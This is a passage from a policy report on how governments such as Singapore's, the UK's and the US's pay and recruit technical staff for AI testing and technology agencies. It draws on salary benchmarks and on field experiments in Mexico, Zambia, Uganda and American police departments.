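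Public employers in Singapore seem to pay extra for AI skills. HRD's *Wage premiums for AI-related public sector jobs surge to 107%* reported that PwC analysed 1.6 million job postings and found a premium of up to 107% for AI-related jobs in the public sector. But the premium is relative to other jobs in the same sector, so a high one can also mean that those jobs pay modestly. The Ministry of Manpower has told parliament that it has no data of its own on pay for AI skills.

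Open Government Products, a government software team, goes further than the central reviews by promising in *Life@OGP* to base offers on a person's market worth instead of their employment history. This helps people whose last employer underpaid them, such as researchers coming from universities. Staff also discuss pay openly. The team's *Our hiring process* gives a timeline of three to five weeks for three or four rounds of interviews and practical assessments. The average US federal hire takes much longer, though that average also covers steps before and after the interviews.

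### Resignations and retrenchments

Competitive pay has not stopped technologists from leaving. *Attrition in the Public Service* (Chan, 2022) reports that the resignation rate on the main management scheme reached 9.9% in 2021, a ten-year high, and that the rate for technology staff was higher, though Chan did not give the figure. Singh (2022), in *Toll on Public Service at Forefront of Fight Against COVID-19 Pandemic*, asked how the government would get its share of such staff. Chan's answer was to hire from outside, retrain existing officers and combine similar projects so that they needed fewer people.

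Only 2% to 3% of teachers resign each year (Ministry of Education, *Average and Median Attrition Rates of Teachers across 30-year Period*, 2025). The government also benchmarks their pay to the market, and gave them raises of 2% to 9% in 2026 (Ministry of Education, *Keeping Teacher and Allied Educators' Salaries Competitive*, 2026). The difference probably depends more on how many other employers want each group than on how the government sets pay.

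In July 2026 GovTech began cutting some technology jobs while recruiting for others. It wants to build and run its own systems instead of managing contractors, so it needs more engineers and data specialists and fewer project managers. The first phase affected 305 people, of whom 102 stayed or moved to other roles, 110 began retraining and 93 lost their jobs, according to the digital ministry (MDDI, 2026). GovTech (2026) told staff in a letter that two more phases would follow within two years and that it expected to end up with more employees than before.

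GovTech had tried for several years to change its mix of skills through ordinary departures and targeted recruitment, but the ministry said this had not gone far enough. Market salaries can help an agency hire, but they do not give its existing contract managers engineering skills. The cuts also weaken one of the usual attractions of public employment, since recruits can no longer assume that a job at GovTech is much safer than one at a company.

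### Whether high pay explains good government

Singapore's leaders credit competitive pay with helping them recruit able and honest people. Wong's best example for specialist hiring is from when he headed the energy regulator, which had to build a gas terminal but had nobody with the experience. Despite his personnel staff's doubts, he hired a project leader at a salary far above his own, and the terminal opened on time and within budget. However, this is only one successful hire, and Wong cites it to argue for higher pay.

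His evidence on ministers is weaker. Before the last election he asked several senior permanent secretaries and company chiefs to enter politics, but none agreed. None of the company chiefs gave him pay as the reason. They would also have had to fight an election and expose their families to public attention, so their refusals do not show how many would have accepted at S$1.8 million.

The long freeze is a rough test of the case for benchmarked pay. Ministers' reference pay fell by 36% and then stayed flat for 15 years, losing value to inflation, yet Wong says Singapore still ranks among the world's leaders for effective and honest government. He argues that the damage from poor recruitment builds up over 15 to 25 years and is hard to reverse by the time anyone notices. He may be right, but such a long delay makes his claim difficult to check.

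It is also hard to tell how much high pay has reduced corruption. The Star notes that cases involving senior officials have been rare, but strict enforcement could account for much of that record. Singapore has had a dedicated anti-corruption bureau since 1952, four decades before it first pegged ministers' pay to private earnings in 1994. High pay has not prevented every offence. In 2024, for example, a court jailed the former transport minister S. Iswaran for accepting valuable gifts while in office. Cross-country studies have mixed findings on whether higher official pay reduces corruption, partly because countries that can afford higher pay often have stronger courts as well.

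Scholarships also make it hard to tell how pay affects retention. The government recruits many officers, including technologists, by paying for their degrees, generally in return for several years of public service. Scholars who stay for that period may do so because of this obligation. To separate the effect of pay, a researcher would need to compare similar officers with and without the obligation, or follow scholars after it ended.

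### Resentment, ethos and inequality

Opposition to ministers' salaries has lasted for decades. In September 2026 three opposition parties said that pay should not be the main reason for entering public service, according to CNA's *Opposition parties criticise ministerial pay hike* (2026). Chan agreed with the principle and said the framework aims to ensure that capable people are "not deterred", a phrase the government chose over "attracted". He added that the 40% discount preserves some sacrifice. His reply is fair for someone who gives up a larger income. A career civil servant may give up little or nothing, although Wong denied that civil servants get a raise when they become ministers in *PM Lawrence Wong's Wrap-up Speech on Government's Response* (2026).

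Some members of parliament pointed out that other well-governed countries pay ministers less. Wong answered that published salaries often leave out pensions, housing and income after leaving office. He also stressed the low cost. Salaries for all political office holders come to about S$55 million a year, and the one-off raises will add at most S$5 million.

A benchmark based on top incomes could also reward ministers when inequality grows. Using the median protects against a few outliers, but if incomes for most of the top 1,000 grow faster than everyone else's, ministers' pay rises with them. This has not happened recently. The benchmark rose by 64%, while incomes rose by 80% for the median citizen earner and by 87% at the 20th percentile, according to figures in the Public Service Division's *Question on political office holders' compensation ranges and bonuses*. However, the formula does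 not prevent it from happening in future. The National Bonus rewards income growth lower down the income distribution, but it is a limited part of the package and would only partly offset a rising benchmark.

Others accept high pay but want more of it to depend on performance. Han (2026) argued for this in *Ministers can be paid more, but link their salary to performance*, and nominated members of parliament suggested a smaller fixed share and longer-term bonus targets, according to CNA's *Political salary debate* (2026). Wong said he would consider publishing more about bonuses, but warned that ranking ministers on visible results would discourage teamwork and unpopular decisions. Paying model testers bonuses based on how many dangerous capabilities they find would create a similar problem, because it would reward alarming reports over accurate ones.

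### What a larger country would lack

Singapore is a city-state, so it needs no regional pay rates and a single agency can oversee the reviews. The same party has governed since 1959 with large majorities, which lets it approve raises despite public anger, though it still waited 15 years to do so. An American president would need money from a Congress that the other party may control, and the sums would be far larger, as with the locality formula.

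The ministerial formula would not transfer directly either. The top 1,000 earners in a country of more than 300 million are a much smaller and richer share of the population than in Singapore, so a larger country would have to use a percentage of earners instead. It would also need the formula less, because it has more qualified people to choose from.

Benchmarking pay by occupation depends much less on Singapore's politics. The President's Pay Agent has recommended separate pay ranges for occupations in the United States, and the federal government could begin with a few technical occupations. It would still have to lift the General Schedule pay ceiling and fund the raises. OPM's special rate for information technology staff failed because the raises weren't funded.

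## Whether pay or public service attracts technical staff

Higher salaries should bring a government more applicants, and abler ones, because people with good outside offers are more likely to consider the job. A common objection is that higher pay also attracts people who care less about the work. In 2011, organisers of a Mexican government programme thought they had to pay above-average wages to get skilled staff into remote and crime-ridden areas, but worried that too high a salary would attract people interested only in the money (Government Executive, 2013). Economists have since tested both claims in field experiments, though with health workers, community agents and police officers rather than AI researchers.

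### Measuring public service motivation

Public service motivation is a person's disposition to work for the public good. Most researchers measure it with a questionnaire that Perry published in 1996, which Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, call the gold standard. People rate on a five-point scale how far they agree with 40 statements on six themes: attraction to policy making, commitment, social justice, civic duty, compassion and self-sacrifice. To get a single score, Dal Bó and colleagues average the answers on each theme, express each average in standard deviations from a comparison group's mean, and then average the six results.

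Applicants for public jobs have a reason to exaggerate their answers, so some researchers look at behaviour instead, such as past volunteering or how much people give to charity. The questionnaire may also suit AI work poorly. A researcher who joins a testing institute because they fear dangerous models, but who dislikes politics, would score low on attraction to policy making.

### How much the work has to be worth

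Dal Bó and colleagues use a simple model of the choice. A candidate accepts a government job if

government salary + value of public service to the candidate ≥ value of the best outside opportunity

In this model, higher pay always attracts applicants with greater ability. Its effect on their motivation to serve the public depends on how ability and motivation are related in the population. If they are unrelated, a raise lowers applicants' average motivation, because the job becomes worthwhile for people who place little value on public service. If people with greater ability are also sufficiently more motivated, a raise can improve both the ability and the motivation of applicants.

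Using the same rule, the table shows how much the non-financial benefits of a government job would have to be worth per year for the early-career engineer and the senior researcher from the earlier pay comparison to take one.

| | Early-career engineer | Senior AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Government salary and deferred benefits | $172,000 | $254,000 |
| Shortfall against a company, excluding shares | $114,000 | $545,000 |
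| Shortfall against a company, including shares | $587,000 | $1.87 million |
| Amount a one-third government raise would add | $57,000 | $85,000 |

A one-third raise would close half the engineer's pay shortfall if the rival employer grants no shares, but less than 5% of the researcher's shortfall against a company that does grant them. With or without the raise, anyone who turns down that company's larger offer to work for the government must value something other than pay very highly. The government therefore need not fear that a raise would attract leading researchers who only want money.

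The fear is more reasonable for applicants without such offers. Raising the salary from $172,000 to $229,000 could attract a programmer whose best alternative pays $200,000 and who has no interest in testing models. If that programmer had the skills, they would still pass a good technical test.

In the model, an extra dollar is also worth the same to everyone. A researcher who owns several million dollars of vested shares may care much less about another $1.87 million than one with student debt would. If so, some of the people who can best afford to take a government salary also have the most difficult conflicts of interest, because of the shares they own.

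### Randomised salaries in Mexico

The Mexican programme hired 350 community development agents to identify what public services were missing in 167 poor municipalities. It advertised the jobs at 106 recruitment sites. A randomly chosen 65 sites offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500), and the other 41 offered 3,750 pesos. Altogether, 2,254 people took a three-hour exam that measured their reasoning, personality and motivation.

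The sites offering the higher salary drew 26% more applicants, but the difference was not statistically significant. The higher salary had a clearer effect on ability, as applicants at those sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on a reasoning test. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on public service motivation.

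That last difference is small, and other measures of public spirit gave mixed results. Applicants at the high-salary sites were about 10 percentage points less likely to have done charity work in the past year, but gave slightly more to a shared pot in a hypothetical game. The experiment is good evidence that a raise of this size did not reduce motivation, and weak evidence that the raise increased it. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* points out that the experiment did not test whether more able applicants later did the job better.

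The Mexican result probably applies best where a government can pay close to the market rate, as Singapore does for many engineers. The Mexican applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos a month in their last job, between the two salaries on offer, and only 14% were employed when they applied. Leading AI researchers usually already have jobs that pay several times what an agency can offer.

### Career and community posters in Zambia

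*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested how well career prospects, rather than pay, attract applicants. In 2010, Zambia's government was recruiting for a new civil service job, health assistant in remote villages. The recruitment posters didn't mention pay. In half of 48 districts, they advertised the job as a way to "gain skills and boost your career". In the other half, they used the line "Want to serve your community?"

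All the recruits then spent a year in the same training and learned the same facts about promotion, so later differences in performance came mainly from who had applied and been chosen, rather than from different incentives at work.

Among the 1,585 people interviewed, those from the career districts had better exam results and were more likely to want a higher-ranking job. On average they were somewhat less attached to their communities, though the difference was not statistically significant. Among the three most skilled applicants for each post, attachment did not differ between the two groups of districts. Selection panels mostly chose from these top applicants, so the career posters brought in more skilled recruits who were just as attached to their communities.

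Those recruits also made 29% more household visits and organised twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower. The recruits were no more likely to leave.

This suggests that an agency can appeal to applicants' ambition and still hire committed staff if it selects carefully. The career posters might have led to less committed hires if applicants had been picked at random. AISI uses technical tests and interviews, so it should be freer to advertise pay and career benefits than an agency that relies on résumés and self-ratings.

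The career appeal would work differently for AI staff. The Zambian posters advertised career advancement within the health service, and just over half of the people qualified to apply had been out of work or unpaid in the previous year. A government job often helps an AI researcher's career mainly by leading to work outside government. That prospect could help an agency recruit people but also encourage them to leave.

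Promises of advancement may also go unfulfilled. Ashraf and colleagues report that by 2019, only five of the 307 health assistants who completed the training had applied for the further professional training needed for promotion.

### Pay as a signal in Uganda

Advertising high pay did more harm in an experiment in Uganda. Deserranno (2015), in *Essays in Development Economics*, studied how BRAC, a large development charity, recruited women to provide basic health care in their villages. The women also sold household goods such as soap and salt, and their profits were their only pay. Existing workers' earnings varied widely, so BRAC could truthfully advertise different figures for the same job. Its leaflets gave the highest monthly earnings (200,000 shillings, or about $59) in some villages, the average (30,000 shillings) in others and the lowest (7,000 shillings) in the rest.

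According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, the highest advertised earnings figure drew an average of three applicants per vacancy, and the lowest drew two. But women who had volunteered in health care were 36% less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure. The recruits it attracted gave 55% less when asked to donate to a health charity and were 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years.

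Deserranno attributes this to what people inferred about the job from its pay. BRAC was new to these villages, so people had to guess how much of the work was health care and how much was selling. In a separate test with about 6,800 women, those shown the highest earnings were 17% more likely than those shown the lowest to see the job as mainly a way to make money. People would not draw this inference from the salary of a job they already knew.

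Many engineers are unfamiliar with government AI testing, but a higher salary is unlikely to make it look like a commercial job when companies pay far more. The Ugandan findings on quitting are more relevant. Differences in motivation accounted for about 40% of the gap in quitting between the groups. Disappointment may explain much of the rest, since recruits who saw the highest pay figure earned much less than they had been led to expect.

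American agencies take a similar risk, because the Tech Force and CAISI have advertised salaries that some recruits could not get. An agency could avoid some disappointment by telling each candidate their likely salary before the first interview.

An experiment with agricultural advisers in Sierra Leone produced "no good news" on recruitment, according to slides by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues titled *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*. The slides also report that financial incentives mattered and displaced little motivation.

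### Recruiting messages for the police

Some American police departments have tested whether an appeal to service brings in recruits. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Changing Police Recruitment Messages Attracts a Larger and More Diverse Applicant Pool* describes an experiment that Elizabeth Linos published in 2018. The police in Chattanooga, Tennessee, sent nearly 10,000 randomly chosen households a postcard with one of four messages, and about 12,000 other households got no postcard. The application rates below come from the Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow Appendices* (2019). The numbers of applicants are estimates that assume each message went to 2,500 households.

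| Message | Share who applied | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No postcard | 0.21% | 25 |
| Service ("Are you ready to serve?") | 0.32% | 8 |
| Impact | 0.44% | 11 |
| Long-term career | 0.56% | 14 |
| Challenge ("Are you up for the challenge?") | 0.60% | 15 |

The career and challenge postcards clearly drew more applicants than sending nothing, but the service postcard did not. This does not prove that the challenge message works better than the service message, because the two differed by only about seven applicants, which could easily be chance.

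Results elsewhere were mixed. In Portland, Oregon, a postcard that gave the starting salary and bonuses did better than one about serving the neighbourhood, which drew no applications. In Tacoma, Washington, the service message worked for people who were not military veterans. Across three cities, it also raised the share of applicants who were Black. In Fort Worth, Texas, where the police emailed people who had already expressed interest, neither a service message nor a career message made a detectable difference.

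The People Lab's *Evidence-Based Strategies for Hiring a Strong and Diverse Workforce* (2022) argues that appeals to public service keep reaching the same kinds of candidates. This could also be true of recruiting for AI testing, since people who worry about AI risks probably already know about AISI. An advertisement about the technical problem of breaking a new model's safeguards might reach a security engineer who has never considered government work.

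An agency could test this cheaply. Chattanooga's postcards cost $4,000, or $500 for each of the eight recipients who joined the police. OPM could send different messages to random groups of the 35,000 people who expressed interest in the Tech Force, although the Fort Worth result suggests that wording matters less once people are interested.

### Applying, accepting and staying

Pay can affect whether people apply without affecting whether they accept the job or stay. *Nudging Diversity* (Linos, 2021) divides recruitment into applying, passing an assessment, accepting the job, performing well and staying. A tool that improves one step may not improve the next.

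Government technology programmes in the United States have attracted many applicants, about ten for each planned place in the Tech Force and more than 100 for each in Homeland Security's AI Corps. Many people will therefore consider government technology work at government salaries. However, an agency that tests frontier models needs to know how many applicants could have joined a leading AI company, which these ratios do not measure.

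In Mexico, higher pay had a larger effect on acceptance than on applications. About 43% of those selected for a low-salary job accepted, compared with 58% for a high-salary job. Most of the additional acceptances came from people the programme would otherwise have failed to reach when it called three to four weeks after the exam, and very few came from people who would otherwise have said no. Some of the unreachable candidates may have found other work or lost interest.

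American agencies usually keep candidates waiting much longer than that, especially when a job needs a security clearance. Police departments have similar trouble. The Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow* (2019) reports that the average time from application to appointment is 43 weeks, and that in many departments more than half of candidates drop out without failing any step. In Los Angeles, a clearer email and a text reminder led 15% more candidates to submit a long background form. Regular contact costs far less than a higher salary, so an agency should try it first.

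Higher pay also made up for inconvenient locations. Among Mexican candidates the programme reached, only about 25% accepted a low-salary job more than 200 km from home, while about 80% accepted a high-salary one. An AI agency can offer remote work or a choice of offices instead of higher pay. The AI Security Institute lets staff work partly from home and use government offices in six cities besides London. As noted earlier, American workers would give up about 8% of their salary to work from home half the time. At that rate, the flexibility could be worth about £9,000 a year to someone earning £110,000, though the benefit is smaller if the rival company offers the same.

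Whether technical staff stay depends on how outside offers change after they join. OpenAI's pay in London has recently risen much faster than AISI's, so a researcher who was content with the pay gap when joining AISI could find it much larger a year later. A recruitment bonus does not help close that gap once it ends, but a retention payment or regular salary review might.

Departures are poor evidence of whether pay matters unless the employer records why people left. The US government dismissed many of the technologists who left in 2025, and Singapore's published resignation rates do not show how many people left for money.

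### What governments offer besides pay

The AI Security Institute promises recruits access to several companies' unreleased models, ample computing power and direct influence on how governments handle advanced AI. It also offers freedom from product deadlines, the chance to publish, and five days a year for learning.

Access to models attracts people only if they could not get it elsewhere. A researcher at a leading company can study its newest model earlier and in more depth than an outside tester. The Star reports that AISI's researchers do not learn how the companies trained their models. AISI's advantage is that its staff can compare models from competing companies, so the institute probably appeals more to academics, who often lack early access, and to people interested in the whole industry.

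Influence on policy is harder for a company to match. AISI has no power to regulate, but Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds. Testers can therefore see results without a new law. That influence depends on companies continuing to share their models and on ministers paying attention.

Neither government gives staff unlimited freedom to publish. CAISI has stopped publishing, and AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, according to The Star. A candidate who cares about publishing could ask which results the agency would let them release.

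Some people may take a government job to improve their prospects with companies such as the Tech Force's partners. A government employee who hopes to work for a company may test its models less strictly. An agency that advertises its jobs as a route into industry therefore needs rules on job negotiations and cooling-off periods.

Job security in the United States has attracted candidates less strongly since the dismissals of 2025. Former US Digital Service staff have suggested that the political climate may also deter candidates who would accept the salary. An agency cannot fix these problems alone, but it can offer longer terms and explain clearly when it may end an appointment early.

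### Whether mission makes up for pay

Supporters of government AI institutes often say that a sense of mission makes up for lower pay. Their best evidence is the people who have joined, such as the AISI staff who gave up far higher pay. Ian Hogarth, who sold his Anthropic stake, said he believed in "getting the technology right" and thought government had a role. These accounts seem sincere, but they all come from people who took the jobs.

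An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose an institute makes offers to 100 researchers, 78 of whom care strongly about its mission.

| | Accept | Decline | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care strongly about the mission | 18 | 60 | 23% |
| Do not | 2 | 20 | 9% |

A journalist who interviews the 20 people who joined will hear 18 of them talk about the mission. The mission matters, since people who care about it are more than twice as likely as others to accept the job. But more than three quarters of the people who care about it still decline, and the journalist's interviews leave them out.

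The police research shows the same problem. When the Behavioral Insights Team asked 1,194 serving officers why they had joined, a desire to help people in the community ranked first. A department that relied on that survey would have chosen the postcard about service, which did no better in Chattanooga than sending no postcard.

Evidence that pay is the main obstacle has weaknesses too. The American personnel chiefs who blamed pay were not reporting candidates' own reasons. Candidates may also blame pay because it is more polite than criticising the job or the government. Others may avoid mentioning pay for fear of sounding greedy, as the Singapore company chiefs who refused to enter politics may have done.

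Agencies could learn more by asking everyone who receives an offer what their best alternative pays and why they accepted or declined, and by repeating the questions when employees leave. The answers would still be opinions, but they would include those of people who declined.

A randomised test of salaries would be more convincing but is impractical for a single institute. To detect an effect as large as the one in Mexico, where acceptance rose from 43% to 58%, an agency would need to make roughly 350 offers, half at each salary. That is more than three times the number of technical staff AISI had by 2026. Several agencies could reach 350 by pooling their offers over a few years, if they agreed on comparable jobs and had legal authority to vary the salary.
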